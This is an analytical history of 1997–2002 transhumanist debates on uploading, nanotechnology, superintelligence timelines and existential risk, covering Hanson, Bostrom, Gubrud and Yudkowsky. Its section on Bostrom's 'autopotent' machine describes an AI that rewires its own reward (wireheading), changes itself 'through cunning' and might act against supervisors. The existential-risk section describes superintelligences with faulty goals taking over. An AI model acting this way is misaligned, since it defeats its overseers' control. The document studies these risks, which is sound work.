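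Hanson also expected uploads to change in character. Copies would inherit their originals' values almost perfectly, and the uploads most willing to work hard for little pay would leave the most copies. Investors would speed this up by seeking out such people and lending to them. Soon, most minds in the world might descend from a handful of volunteers who valued life even when it was hard or short. He thought biological evolution had become too slow to keep up with social change, but copying would make natural selection a powerful force in human history again.

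He thought delaying uploads would make matters worse. Computers would keep improving during the delay, so when uploading came, copies would be cheaper and faster, the change would be more sudden, and the first few people to upload would have a greater advantage over everyone else. In a footnote he reached the opposite conclusion about assemblers. A later start would probably make their arrival less abrupt, because ordinary manufacturing would have had time to catch up. He added that designing nanotechnology in advance could make the change more sudden, which complicates Drexler's proposal that engineers design ahead as a safety measure.

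Hanson also drew on the computer designs in Drexler's *Nanosystems* to calculate that a human-shaped upload about 7 millimetres tall could think and move some 260 times faster than a person, on about 16 watts. Billions of them might live in one high-rise, if it had enough power and cooling. In the paper's acknowledgements, he thanked Vinge, Moravec, Merkle, More and Hal Finney, and credited many of the discussions to the Extropians list.

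### A philosophy that aims to predict

Nick Bostrom joined these discussions as a young philosopher at the London School of Economics. In *Predictions from Philosophy?*, Bostrom (1997) proposed what he called a new type of philosophy, aimed at prediction. He revised the paper twice, the second time in September 1998, and thanked Drexler, Hanson and Finney for comments.

Bostrom began by arguing that the division of intellectual labour neglects some questions about the future because they are too complicated for any single science. Specialists ignore them or leave them to politicians and the popular press, although a few concern the survival of intelligent life. He wanted some first-rate thinkers to become generalists, or "polymaths", who would study these questions full time. They would complement specialists by knowing enough of each science to see how its results bear on the whole.

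Bostrom gave three reasons why philosophers were suited to this. First, new subjects have often developed within philosophy before becoming separate fields. Second, philosophers are trained to analyse arguments and clarify concepts, though he warned that they would have to learn a great deal of science. Third, some old philosophical puzzles have practical consequences. For example, whether a person survives having their brain scanned and destroyed is a traditional kind of question about personal identity, but the answer people accept will affect how many choose to upload their minds.

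His first example was the doomsday argument, developed by the astrophysicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie. One urn contains ten numbered balls and another contains a million. You draw ball number 7 from one of them without knowing which urn it is. The chance of drawing that ball is one in ten from the small urn and one in a million from the large one, so if both urns were equally likely beforehand, the odds are now 100,000 to 1 that you drew from the small one. Carter and Leslie applied the same reasoning to people. Roughly sixty billion humans were born before you, which is much less surprising if 100 billion people will ever live than if many trillions will. They concluded that we should think early extinction more likely than we did before. Bostrom had once thought he could explain what was wrong with this argument, but he was no longer certain.

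The example shows why Bostrom wanted philosophers involved, since the dispute is partly about probability and no experiment will settle it. It also shows the limits of his proposal, because a generalist can identify the important questions without being able to answer them. Bostrom answered many of the paper's questions with opinions, which he clearly labelled as such.

### Each technology produces the other

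Bostrom thought it plausible that superhuman AI and strong nanotechnology, his term for the kind Drexler had proposed, would each quickly lead to the other. This was his most important claim for grouping the three technologies, though he gave it only a few sentences.

A superhuman AI could lead to nanotechnology by telling people how to build nanomachines. Bostrom had already identified bootstrapping as the main difficulty, because it is hard to make the first nanomachine without nanoscale tools. He expected a sufficiently intelligent designer to find a way. That is reasonable if what's needed is a good plan, but if it is years of laboratory work, the AI would have to wait for results, like Drexler's automated engineers. The argument also assumes that strong nanotechnology is feasible, as Bostrom noted.

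The second direction was to use nanotechnology to build structural replicas of the best human brains out of much faster parts. Signals travel more slowly in the brain than in electronic circuits, so a replica could think several orders of magnitude faster than the original. Adding extra neurons and connections should then be fairly straightforward. In a note, Bostrom called this argument very oversimplified. A mind running a million times faster would experience the outside world as a million times slower, which would make its senses hard to use and might damage it psychologically.

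The second direction seems stronger because it does not require anyone to understand intelligence. But someone still has to record the structure of a living person's brain in detail and know which details matter, which is the same knowledge Hanson's uploads needed. Nanotechnology might supply the hardware and the recording instruments, but not the neuroscience needed to identify the details that matter. "Quickly" could therefore mean anything from months to decades, and Bostrom gave no figure.

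Drexler had described a gradual loop in which better design software and better molecular machines improve each other. Bostrom made the simpler and more dramatic claim that either technology, once complete, would soon lead to the other, so a society that prepared for only one would soon face both.

His definition of superintelligence included enhanced humans as well as computers. Brain tissue grown outside a skull would count if it was capable enough, and so would a combination of brain and electronics, or a human brain treated with nootropics, drugs that improve mental performance. A person enhanced to this degree could work out how to build nanomachines just as an AI could. No known drug comes close to this standard, but under his definition a breakthrough in any of the three fields might count as the decisive one.

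Bostrom also saw dangers in nanotechnology. He described grey goo, but thought military use a greater threat, particularly by terrorists or in a standoff like the Cold War. He connected the danger to a puzzle in astronomy. If technological civilisations are common, some should have sent self-replicating probes across the galaxy, yet we see no sign of any. Nanotechnology would make such probes easy to build, but perhaps almost every civilisation that invents it destroys itself before sending any. Bostrom thought this was possible, but that an improbable step in the evolution of life was a better explanation.

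### A machine that can rewire itself

The same paper contains an early analysis of how a superintelligence might be motivated. Bostrom called a system "autopotent" if it had a good understanding of its own construction and full control over it. He thought superintelligences would tend to become autopotent, since they would easily learn how they worked and might obtain the power to change themselves, with permission or through cunning.

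Suppose the designers motivate such a system by rewarding it with pleasure when it solves a hard physics problem. If the system ultimately wants pleasure, it can get it faster by adjusting its own circuits to put itself into exactly the state it would have been in after succeeding. It can also make the pleasure as intense and lasting as it likes. It would then have no interest in physics. Later writers called this behaviour wireheading.

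Bostrom's solution was to give the system a goal outside itself. If its goal is to have the physics problem solved, feeling pleased does not help, and neither does falsely believing it has found the answer. It can predict that rewiring itself would leave the problem unsolved, so it has no reason to do so. Designers might also give it the goal of keeping its motives stable.

The diagnosis is convincing, given the assumptions, but Bostrom did not explain how to install a goal about the world, which is the difficult part of the remedy. Designers can reward a system only for something they observe, such as a proof that looks correct, so the system may end up pursuing the reward or the appearance of a proof. He also mentioned, in a parenthesis, that the system would take the direct route to pleasure only if it was convinced its human supervisors would not interfere, but he did not discuss what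 it might do about supervisors who would.

Bostrom saw the same issue in human enhancement. Drugs that alter desires would let people choose what to want, so their desires about their own desires would come to determine much of their behaviour. Anyone predicting the far future would then mainly need to know what physics allows and what the most powerful agents would choose to want once they could. He also warned against assuming that superintelligences would take up art or pure science for fun, as people do, because a being that can attach pleasure to any activity might as well attach it to something useful.

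### The arithmetic of *How Long Before Superintelligence?*

In *Predictions from Philosophy?* Bostrom put the chance of superintelligence within 40 years at more than 50 per cent. He set out the supporting argument in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998), which hardly mentions nanotechnology. If the argument is sound, superintelligence could arrive early in the twenty-first century on computers descended from those of the 1990s, whatever happened to Drexler's programme.

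The first step is to estimate how much computing the brain does. Bostrom took 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 synapses each, signals crossing each synapse 100 times a second, and 5 bits per signal:

10¹¹ × 5,000 × 100 × 5 = 2.5 × 10¹⁷,

which he gave as 10¹⁷ operations per second. He regarded this as an upper limit, because the brain seems to use many neurons to do the work of one. For a lower figure he turned to Moravec, who had compared the retina with computer programs that detect edges in images. Moravec worked out how much computing a program needs to match that small piece of nervous tissue, scaled the result up to the whole brain, and got 10¹⁴ operations per second. The two estimates differ by a factor of about a thousand.

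Bostrom's second step was to extrapolate hardware speed. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second, and supercomputer speeds were doubling every 12 to 18 months. At that rate, he estimated, machines would reach Moravec's figure between 2004 and 2008, after about six doublings. Reaching the upper limit would take about 17 doublings, which gives 2015 with the faster doubling time and 2024 with the slower one. AI researchers might have to wait up to ten years longer for such machines, since the first ones would go to other users.

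Bostrom cautioned that Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about 15 years, which from 1997 meant until about 2012. Both of his dates for the upper limit are later than that. Only his lower estimate falls within the period, and it assumes that programmers can imitate groups of a thousand neurons very efficiently.

Software is the third step and the most uncertain. Bostrom did not expect success from projects like CYC, whose staff had spent over a decade typing in facts and rules by hand. He preferred to copy the brain's basic principles and let a machine learn as a child does. This would require fast hardware, plenty of sensory input, the right learning rules and a suitable initial structure. Cameras and microphones could already supply the input. He doubted that backpropagation, the standard way to train artificial neural networks, would be enough, because its training time rose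 steeply with network size and it needed detailed feedback that the real world seldom provides. He guessed that the brain uses only a few learning rules and that neuroscientists were close to finding them.

The initial structure worried him more. If each human ability depended on its own intricate, genetically specified circuit, copying the brain could take a very long time. He cited evidence against this. When researchers redirected visual signals into the hearing region of newborn ferrets' brains, that region became sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. Young brains often recover from large injuries because other areas take over. The cortex also looks much the same across regions and even across species. This suggests that the cortex is a fairly general learning device, and that engineers may need relatively little information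 to build something like it.

From there Bostrom guessed that neuroscientists would know enough in about 15 years, or around 2012. He rightly called this a wild guess, since the experiments make it plausible that the principles are few but don't show how long it takes to find them. He pointed out that computational neuroscience had barely existed 15 years earlier, but that shows only that the field was moving quickly, not how much work remained.

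He also had to explain why earlier predictions of intelligent machines had failed. He argued that researchers had worked for decades on computers about as powerful as an insect's brain, because falling budgets cancelled out falling prices. No program could have reached human level on such hardware. That is probably correct, and it removes one reason for pessimism, but it does not show that hardware was the only thing missing.

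The last technical step is from human-level AI to superintelligence. If hardware continued to double in speed every 18 months, an AI of human ability would think twice as fast after 18 months and eight times as fast after four and a half years, even if nobody improved its program. AIs would also help to design better AIs, and they could share skills directly. A human expert has to teach a student for years, but one AI could copy another's trained network and immediately perform as well. These advantages do not depend on Good's assumption that each machine can design a more intelligent successor, so this part of the case is stronger than his.

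Bostrom then asked whether people would choose to build such machines. Every improvement on the way would be profitable, and many would have military uses, so he saw no natural place to stop. He acknowledged that resistance might grow as machines approached human-level intelligence. He thought developers would build the machines if they could guarantee that the machines would never harm people, and would probably build them even without that guarantee.

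Moravec's paper, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), predicted that cheap machines would have the necessary power in the 2020s. Supercomputers passed his figure of 10¹⁴ by 2005. In a 2008 postscript, Bostrom explained that he had outlined the case for superintelligence by 2033 without denying that there was a case against it, and put the probability at less than 50 per cent.

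### The World Transhumanist Association

Early in 1998 Bostrom founded the World Transhumanist Association with David Pearce, a British philosopher who wanted to use drugs and genetic engineering to abolish suffering in humans and animals. (Bostrom's *Predictions from Philosophy?* gives the year as 1997.) They wanted the association to include transhumanists of all political views and hoped to make the subject academically respectable. Some critics had found the earlier groups cultish. The association also published a journal, whose first volume included Moravec's paper on hardware.

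Bostrom had already described the shared assumption in *Predictions from Philosophy?* and named it the Technology Postulate. It holds that, if civilisation survives, several items on a list will be feasible within 70 years. The list includes superhuman intelligence, constant happiness, unlimited lifespan, uploading, the beginning of galactic colonisation and Drexler's nanotechnology. He thought nanotechnology and machine intelligence were the most important technologies, and that the possibilities ranged from unlimited bliss to the extinction of intelligent life.

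He took a broad view of who could be a transhumanist. Someone who thought that only a century-long ban on new technology could prevent a nanotechnological catastrophe would qualify, as long as she had reached this view by weighing consequences and not from a general fear of technology. Many Extropians would have found such a ban intolerable. Max More kept a separate identity for his own movement. The third version of *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) was subtitled "A Transhumanist Declaration" and presented extropianism as one "brand" of transhumanism.

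The association had two founding documents, a short Transhumanist Declaration and a much longer list of frequently asked questions (FAQ). Bostrom produced the FAQ with contributions from Pearce, More, the disability rights activist Kathryn Aegis and the neuroscience student Anders Sandberg, and more than fifty people commented on drafts. An entry on superintelligence, posted to the Extropians list as *FAQ* in August 1998, condensed the argument of *How Long Before Superintelligence?* into a few paragraphs for newcomers. The argument was that Moore's law would provide the hardware and neuroscience would provide the learning rules.

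The Declaration supported people's right to use technology to extend their mental and physical capacities, and described openness to new technology as more promising than attempts to ban it. It said it would be tragic if technophobia and unnecessary prohibitions prevented the benefits, or if a disaster or war involving advanced technologies wiped out intelligent life. It did not say what to do when avoiding one of these outcomes made the other more likely.

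## Which technology should come first: order of arrival and existential risk, 1997–2002

By the time of the Transhumanist Declaration, members of the Extropians list had already proposed reconciling speed with safety by changing the order in which the technologies arrived. In a message of 1 September 1997, Bostrom quoted another member, Dan Clemmensen, who saw no way past the danger of "evil goo" (his name for replicators designed to be destructive) except to bring about the singularity first. Bostrom called the proposal interesting but replied only about the word "singularity", which Clemmensen used in Vinge's sense. He suggested calling the limit of prediction "the horizon" instead, because he worried that people would treat Vinge's term as an excuse not to think about the future.

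### Gubrud's arms race

Hurrying towards superhuman intelligence makes sense as a safety measure only if the other defences are very poor. Drexler had put his hopes in active shields. Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland made a careful case for pessimism in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper for a Foresight Institute conference. He was worried about governments, and his argument hardly depended on grey goo.

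A country whose factories can copy themselves can keep doubling its arsenal at little cost. Most countries, Gubrud noted, have enough raw materials for arsenals many times larger than any in history. If two rivals can each double their forces every month and one starts six months late, it will have one sixty-fourth of the other's forces for as long as both keep doubling. So each has a strong reason to start first, even if neither wants a war. Once large forces face each other at sea and in space, whoever shoots first may destroy much of the other side's strength, so a crisis also gives both sides a reason to attack early.

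Nuclear weapons had produced a stalemate, but Gubrud thought new weapons might neutralise them. He did not expect any country to stay ahead long enough to impose order. The cost of developing assemblers rises steeply the earlier a country wants them, so even a huge effort would gain a lead of a few years at most. He doubted that politicians would use such a lead to attack a nuclear power. He also expected local manufacturing to shrink world trade, which would remove a reason to keep the peace just as countries became able to fight over the oceans, Antarctica and space. He concluded that the world would eventually need an integrated international security system.

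Gubrud's argument is about incentives, so safer laboratories would not address it. But it depends on factories that copy themselves quickly, which Gubrud acknowledged nobody was close to building. He also applied the argument to weapons production run entirely by advanced AI. Anyone who wanted to avoid a nanotechnological arms race by building AI therefore had to explain why AI would not lead to one too.

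### Yudkowsky's case for haste

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was 19 at the beginning of 1999, became the most determined advocate of getting AI first. In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky (2008) traced this to a debate among fellow enthusiasts in 1997 or 1998. Some of them thought unassailable walls of diamond would make defence against nanoweapons easy. He objected that diamond does not withstand a nuclear bomb, and that programmers could not even secure computer networks, where they can inspect every bit. By the end of the debate he had noticed, for the first time, that humanity might die out. He still planned to build AI as fast as possible, but now he also wanted to have it before nanotechnology.

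In *Major Technologies*, a January message to the list, Yudkowsky (1999) predicted that the first uses of nanotechnology would be entirely destructive. He thought naive researchers would publish their results and someone would reduce the Earth to grey goo. He doubted that human enhancement could arrive in time, because people whose brains had been altered in infancy would still have to grow up. His main hope was a "quick kill" with AI. Meanwhile, he wanted nanotechnology researchers to work in threes and take the best available truth tests. Ideally they would keep their equipment on the Moon next to a nuclear weapon, though he considered this unlikely. He expected the outcome to be settled by 2025.

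Billy Brown, another member, had told him in late 1998 that he found grey goo implausible. Brown argued that even a fairly specialised assembler would have more components than a space shuttle, and that people would have to design them. He expected progress to come in small steps, with no group getting far ahead of the rest. This is a good objection to sudden catastrophe, but a weaker one to Gubrud's arms race, which requires only that several countries advance together. It also counts against Yudkowsky's remedy, because if the slowness of human designers keeps nanotechnology safe, a superhuman designer would remove that protection.

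Brown had another reason to dislike the remedy: he did not trust any single being with unlimited power. He preferred that a large community of near-equals bring about the singularity, because they could restrain one another.

In January Brown defended the Foresight Institute's work on safety and pointed out that the nuclear weapons of the day could not end civilisation. Yudkowsky answered that active shields might stop malfunctioning assemblers but were "a pipe dream" against military ones. He called Gubrud's paper the only halfway sane analysis he had seen. He conceded that Brown's point about nuclear war was reassuring, but asked members not to start one deliberately, whatever they thought its effects would be.

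In August, a member called den Otter objected that a superintelligence would be a far worse weapon than goo. He argued that people could trick goo, avoid it or leave the planet, because it is stupid, whereas a superintelligence would find a way around every defence. He would rather upload himself than trust an AI.

Yudkowsky (1999), in *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)*, replied that he feared deliberate weapons more than goo, and that it hardly matters whether something vaporises the planet or burns it to charcoal. He guessed that after the first assembler, military goo would take three months, spacecraft six months, shields against accidental goo a year, a lunar colony two years and uploading four. He did not explain how he reached these figures. On this timetable, military goo would arrive nine months before shields against even accidental goo, and too early for anyone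 to escape by uploading or settling on the Moon. He still refused to hinder nanotechnology, because sabotage would invite attacks on AI researchers and would stop only the people he could influence, who were probably the least dangerous.

Yudkowsky answered the worry about AI by arguing that an AI, unlike a nanoweapon, can have a conscience. In reply to the argument that AI would start its own arms race, he guessed that a self-improving AI would jump from below human intelligence to far above it. With luck, the early versions would be too stupid to be dangerous, the late ones would be too clever for anyone to control, and the stages between would pass too quickly to matter. But an AI that no one can control is safe only if it has the right goals, and den Otter had already pointed out that it need not have a conscience. Yudkowsky admitted that he might be as naive about AI as he thought the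 nanotechnology company Zyvex was about weapons.

### *The Plan to Singularity*

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) turned the argument into a plan to create at least one greater-than-human mind with enough power to prevent catastrophe. Yudkowsky proposed building a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person and sets off Good's intelligence explosion by redesigning itself. He set 2010 as the target and preferred 2005. These dates were his estimate of the deadline for beating nanotechnology, not the dates he considered most likely.

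Volunteers would write the core of the program and publish the code. Software companies would use the program to find errors in their own software, and the money they saved would create an industry that improved the AI further. A non-profit institute would pay for the final stage. Yudkowsky thought that about $100,000 would be enough to start. After he and others set up the Singularity Institute in July 2000, he marked much of the plan as obsolete because he had come to think that a private team might do the whole job with fewer resources.

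In an appendix comparing the possible routes, Yudkowsky estimated when each technology would arrive at the current rate of progress if none of the others came first.

| Technology | Yudkowsky's estimate |
|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology | 2010 |
| Adults with brains altered to make them more rational | 2015 |
| AI | 2020 |
| Devices that join a mind to a computer | 2020 |
| People enhanced as children and now old enough to contribute | 2030 |
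| Uploading | 2040 |
| Widespread uploading | 2060 |

He thought AI could gain the ten years it needed on nanotechnology, because AI research is easy to invest in and fairly easy to speed up. Uploading had to gain thirty years and would be much harder to speed up. In his August message, he had added that people could work on AI over a network of home computers, whereas brain surgery needs a hospital.

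The second row is the weak point, because by his own dates altering adult brains was five years closer than AI. The altered people would be more rational but not superintelligent. He thought they might still be hard to corrupt, which could help a world that had just acquired nanotechnology. He expected most governments to ban such work, which may be why he did not rely on it.

Yudkowsky also described how to choose between actions that make different futures more likely. One action might lead to nanotechnological war with a probability of 30 per cent and to the singularity with a probability of 50 per cent. Another might lower these to 20 and 45 per cent. If the singularity is worth 100 points, war −100 and anything else 0, the first action scores 50 − 30 = 20 and the second 45 − 20 = 25, so the second is better even though it makes the singularity less likely. If war is worth 0 instead,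 the first is better, by 50 to 45. He wrote that he never did the sums himself because rough comparisons were usually enough.

He applied this reasoning to people who preferred a singularity through uploading. He argued that even if minds that began as human were likely to be kinder, sabotaging AI to favour uploading would make both less likely and war more likely. He did not think humanity could risk being picky about what kind of singularity it got. This follows if every kind of superintelligence is much better than a nanotechnological war. But if a badly designed one would also kill everyone, most of the problem is ensuring that the right kind is built.

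Yudkowsky also planned for nanotechnology arriving before AI. The first priority would then be a self-sustaining space station, so that some humans survived. He also wanted programmers to design a crude seed AI in advance, so that the enormous speed of nanocomputers could make up for its stupidity. If that failed, doctors might attach tiny devices to a volunteer's neurons, in the hope of producing someone clever enough to write the AI or otherwise save the situation. He recognized that weapons would probably come before such devices, because machines that work safely inside a brain are much harder to build than weapons that work in the open air.

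By July 2000 Yudkowsky had become less sure that nanotechnology would arrive suddenly. In a message to the list, he suggested that engineers might at first have to assemble most objects by hand and watch for errors. Materials might cost thousands or millions of dollars a gram, and the price might fall tenfold every year or so. At that rate, a material that started at $1,000 a gram would reach a dollar a kilogram in about six years. He thought this gradual start was probably good news, but he also thought that even machines that could make only diamond would give their owner better fighter jets, and that mass-produced nuclear weapons would follow before long. He worried too that governments would classify nanocomputers as military equipment and keep them from AI researchers.

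### Bostrom's existential risks

In April 2001 Bostrom gave a talk on human extinction at a Foresight Institute gathering in Palo Alto. He posted a written version to the Extropians list on 12 May. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he told the institute's readers that he had paid particular attention to destructive uses of nanotechnology, and wondered whether the paper might become a Foresight white paper. A journal published the paper in 2002 as *Existential Risks*.

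Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that a bad outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. A Nazi-style empire that ruled the world for ten years would be horrible but would not qualify, since humanity could recover. The first atomic test did qualify, because some people at the time could not rule out that it would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists later showed this was impossible, but Bostrom thought people can act only on the probabilities they have.

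He divided existential disasters into four classes, with names inspired by T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending with a whimper.

In a "bang", intelligent life dies out fairly suddenly, through an accident or a deliberate act. Bostrom ranked deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, followed by nuclear war, the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living, badly programmed superintelligence, an engineered virus and accidental grey goo. Asteroids and runaway global warming came last. He ranked accidental goo well below deliberate misuse because he, like Drexler, thought engineers could prevent accidents. His example of bad programming was a machine that is told to solve a mathematical problem, turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, and kills the person who asked the question.

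In a "crunch", humanity survives but never becomes posthuman. Civilisation might collapse after using up the easily mined coal and metal it would need to rebuild, or a world government might stop technological progress for good.

In a "shriek", some people or machines reach a posthuman state but realise only a narrow part of what is possible and desirable. An uploaded person might improve her own mind, use each improvement to find the next, and become powerful enough to stop anyone else from uploading. The future would then reflect only her wishes. A superintelligence with faulty goals, or a small group that controlled the first superintelligence, could narrow the future in the same way.

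In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation gradually loses whatever made it valuable. Bostrom's main example develops Hanson's point about copied minds. Suppose one kind of mind reinvests everything and grows by 10 per cent a year, while another spends a little on music and grows by 9 per cent. If they start equal, the first kind will outnumber the second by nearly a hundred to one after 500 years. If property rights also fail, the music lovers may disappear. Bostrom thought the only way to prevent this might be a single authority at the highest level, which he called a singleton, such as a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence.

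His ranking of the bangs does not show that he thought nanotechnology more dangerous than machine intelligence overall. Superintelligence came fourth, but three of his shrieks involve a mind on a computer taking over or helping others to do so. He considered shrieks substantially probable and crunches much less likely than bangs.

### A quarter or more

Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the probability of existential disaster below 25 per cent, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. The figure covers all four classes of existential disaster, not just extinction. He gave no time limit and did not calculate the figure by adding up the probabilities of separate disasters.

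He did draw on several indirect arguments. One concerned the absence of visible alien civilisations. If the explanation is an improbable early step in the evolution of life, humanity has already passed it. Finding traces of independent life on another planet would be bad news, because it would suggest that the early steps are easy. Another was that films and novels distort people's sense of what is realistic. Few stories end with humanity dying out suddenly and without a fight, so people may underestimate how likely that is. He no longer thought the doomsday argument applied to the actual human situation.

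None of this yields the specific figure of 25 per cent. Bostrom called the number his subjective opinion and added that even a 1 per cent probability would deserve serious attention because so much is at stake. That weaker claim is much easier to defend, and the rest of the paper does not depend on the higher figure.

### Why staying human counts as a catastrophe

Bostrom's list of crunches includes "technological arrest", in which the technology for becoming posthuman proves too difficult and people go on living much as they do now. By a posthuman society, he meant one of highly enhanced beings with much greater mental and physical capacities and much longer lives. Under his definition, technological arrest is an existential catastrophe even if no disaster happens, because people permanently lose most of their potential.

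Human enhancement entered the theory of existential risk both as a possible source of danger and as part of what a catastrophe would destroy. Bostrom concluded that without technology our chances of avoiding existential disaster would be nil. This is true only because he had defined the failure to develop as a disaster. Someone who thinks that a million more years of ordinary human life would be a great success can accept all his facts about nanotechnology and still reject this conclusion. They would disagree with Bostrom about what is valuable, a question he settled by definition, without an argument.

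Bostrom noticed an even stronger version. Most people alive now would like to share in a posthuman future. If a desirable future has to include many of them, a smooth transition that takes eighty years would be a shriek, since almost everyone now living would have died. On that view, the 150,000 deaths then occurring every day were part of a disaster already under way. He did not commit himself to this version, but anyone who accepts it has a strong reason to hurry, whatever happens with nanotechnology.

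He proposed a rule of thumb called "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. He contrasted it with choosing the action that has the best worst case. Because some risk of extinction always remains, the worst case is always extinction, and people following that rule should simply enjoy themselves as if extinction were imminent.

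### Differential technological development

Bostrom agreed with Drexler and Vinge that governments could not reliably ban a technology with large commercial value. An imperfect ban is good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but a single breach could be fatal if it releases a replicator. But people can affect how fast different technologies develop and perhaps the order in which they arrive. Bostrom therefore proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. In biology, for example, governments would promote vaccines, sensors and antiviral drugs while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

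He favoured technologies that would help against many risks at once, such as intelligence amplification, which might make people better at handling every danger, and surveillance, which makes rules easier to enforce. He admitted that enhancement would also help wicked people pursue their ambitions and that dictators could use surveillance. He wanted the public to be able to monitor the agencies that carried out surveillance.

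He also accepted the use of force. If one laboratory had an assembler, others were close to building one and nobody had a defence, he thought responsible countries should regulate assemblers together and press the rest to join. If persuasion failed, he thought they should threaten or attack any country that refused. This is a more explicit version of Drexler's "leading force". It requires leaders to be confident that replicators are much easier to build than defences before anyone has demonstrated either, and a mistaken judgement could start the war they were trying to avoid.

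Superintelligence headed his list of technologies to promote. The argument for getting it before nanotechnology goes roughly as follows:

1. People will have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point, whatever they do.
2. A superintelligence would reduce other dangers. It could advise on policy, and it would speed up work on nanotechnology, which would shorten the time between the first dangerous replicators and adequate defences.
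3. Nanotechnology would do little to reduce the dangers of superintelligence.
4. So superintelligence should come first.

He allowed one main exception. Nanotechnology would make uploading much easier, so anyone who thinks it important to reach superintelligence through uploading rather than AI has a reason to want nanotechnology first.

Some made-up numbers illustrate the argument. Suppose superintelligence has a 40 per cent chance of ending in disaster, and nanotechnology has a 30 per cent chance if it comes first but only 5 per cent if a superintelligence is there to help. The chance of surviving both is 0.7 × 0.6 = 42 per cent with nanotechnology first and 0.6 × 0.95 = 57 per cent with superintelligence first. Because the 0.6 appears in both products, superintelligence should come first however dangerous it is, provided the danger is the same in either order. People would have to face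 that danger eventually in both cases, but it would be smaller with nanotechnology first if they used the extra years to learn how to build superintelligence safely. The 0.6 in the first product would then be higher.

The second premise is also incomplete. Faster progress shortens the dangerous period but starts it sooner, and the superintelligence helps only if it is working for the defenders.

### An illustrative model

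A simple model shows how much depends on whether AI gets safer with time. None of the people in this debate used it, and its numbers are purely illustrative. Let *n* be the yearly hazard from nanotechnology, *T* the number of years until superintelligence, and *s*(*T*) the chance that a superintelligence arriving then is fatal. A successful one ends the danger from nanotechnology. The chance of survival is

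exp(−*nT*) × (1 − *s*(*T*)).

The first factor is the chance of surviving until superintelligence arrives, which falls with each year of delay. If *s* is constant, nothing offsets that fall, so an earlier arrival is always better.

Now suppose that researchers make steady progress on safety, so that *s*(*T*) = 0.5 exp(−*T*/20). A superintelligence would have a 50 per cent chance of being fatal if built today, but only an 18 per cent chance if built in 20 years.

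| Years until superintelligence | Chance that it is fatal | Survival if *n* = 0.02 | Survival if *n* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 39% | 55% | 48% |
| 11 | 29% | 57% | 41% |
| 20 | 18% | 55% | 30% |
| 40 | 7% | 42% | 13% |

The best date is the one at which another year of safety research gains exactly as much as another year of exposure to nanotechnology loses. Setting the derivative to zero gives

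exp(−*T*/20) = *n* / (0.025 + 0.5*n*).

With *n* = 0.02, the right-hand side is about 0.57 and the best *T* is about 11 years. With *n* = 0.05, it is exactly 1 and the best *T* is zero. At that hazard or any higher one, people should launch a superintelligence at once, even though it has a 50% chance of killing them. Two people who agree about AI can therefore disagree completely about how soon to launch it if one thinks nanotechnology is two or three times as dangerous as the other does.

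The model exposes people to nanotechnology from the first day, which is too pessimistic if no one can build it yet. If the danger instead begins in 15 years, waiting adds no risk from nanotechnology before then, and with either value of *n* the best plan is to finish the AI just before year 15, which gives a 76 per cent chance of survival. This is closer to Yudkowsky's situation in 1999, and it supports a weaker conclusion than his. He had a reason to build AI before nanotechnology arrived, but no reason to finish any earlier than necessary if he could spend the remaining time making the AI safer.

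### How Yudkowsky stopped hurrying

Yudkowsky did not see it this way in 1999 because he hardly thought of AI as something that needed to be made safer. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, another of his 2008 essays, he recalled that his strategies up to 2000 had aimed at any superintelligence, by any method, as fast as possible. He had assumed that progress towards it was good and carried no danger, because a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover for itself what was right. This account was slightly hard on his younger self, since in August 1999 he had told den Otter that he worried, though perhaps not enough, about people abusing AI.

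He first studied how to give an AI a morality as a contingency plan, in case his view of ethics was wrong. This work gradually convinced him that an AI could be dangerous, and he gave up on a huge open-source project but kept the rest of his strategy. In 2001 he still meant to start programming as soon as the Singularity Institute had enough money, and he still argued that governments cannot ban technologies. He later thought that changing his mind gradually had been part of the problem, because each small shift let him revise his argument for haste when he should have started again.

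In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) described looking back in late 2002 at his 1997 AI proposals and realising that, so far as they were coherent enough to do anything, they would have killed him and everyone else. He had accepted that nanotechnology could end humanity, but until then he had believed that a superintelligence could not go wrong if humanity survived long enough to build one. He decided to stop and admit that he did not know how to build an AI safely.

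He also stopped accepting the argument from competition. AI researchers often told him that if they delayed to work on safety, less careful rivals would win, and he had once argued the same. He now replied that nature does not grade on a curve, so being the most careful project would not help if that project still got it wrong.

In the model, this means replacing the 0.5 with 1, so that a superintelligence built today is certain to be fatal. Launching at once then gives no chance of survival, and some delay is best however dangerous nanotechnology is. At *n* = 0.05, the best *T* rises from zero to about 14 years, although the chance of survival is only 25 per cent. Yudkowsky could therefore go on fearing nanotechnology and still give up haste, but he needed to be much less confident in his own ability to build a safe AI.

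He wrote his account from memory six years later to teach readers a lesson about reasoning, and he may have made his realisation seem more sudden than it was because that suits the lesson better. The documents from 1999 and 2000 do confirm the main change, since in them he set deadlines and treated the choice between kinds of superintelligence as secondary.

In the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, the AI researcher Shane Legg questioned whether the new policy would do any good. He argued that making AI safe would probably take longer than making it powerful, so a group that insisted on doing the safety work first was unlikely to build the first powerful AI or affect what happened. He also thought that people who studied safety without a concrete design would miss important things. Yudkowsky replied that safety could not be added later as a separate module, because an AI that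 does the right thing has to be designed that way throughout. This answers Legg's point about design but leaves the problem of rivals, since a group that stops prevents only its own mistakes and a careless group may still finish first.

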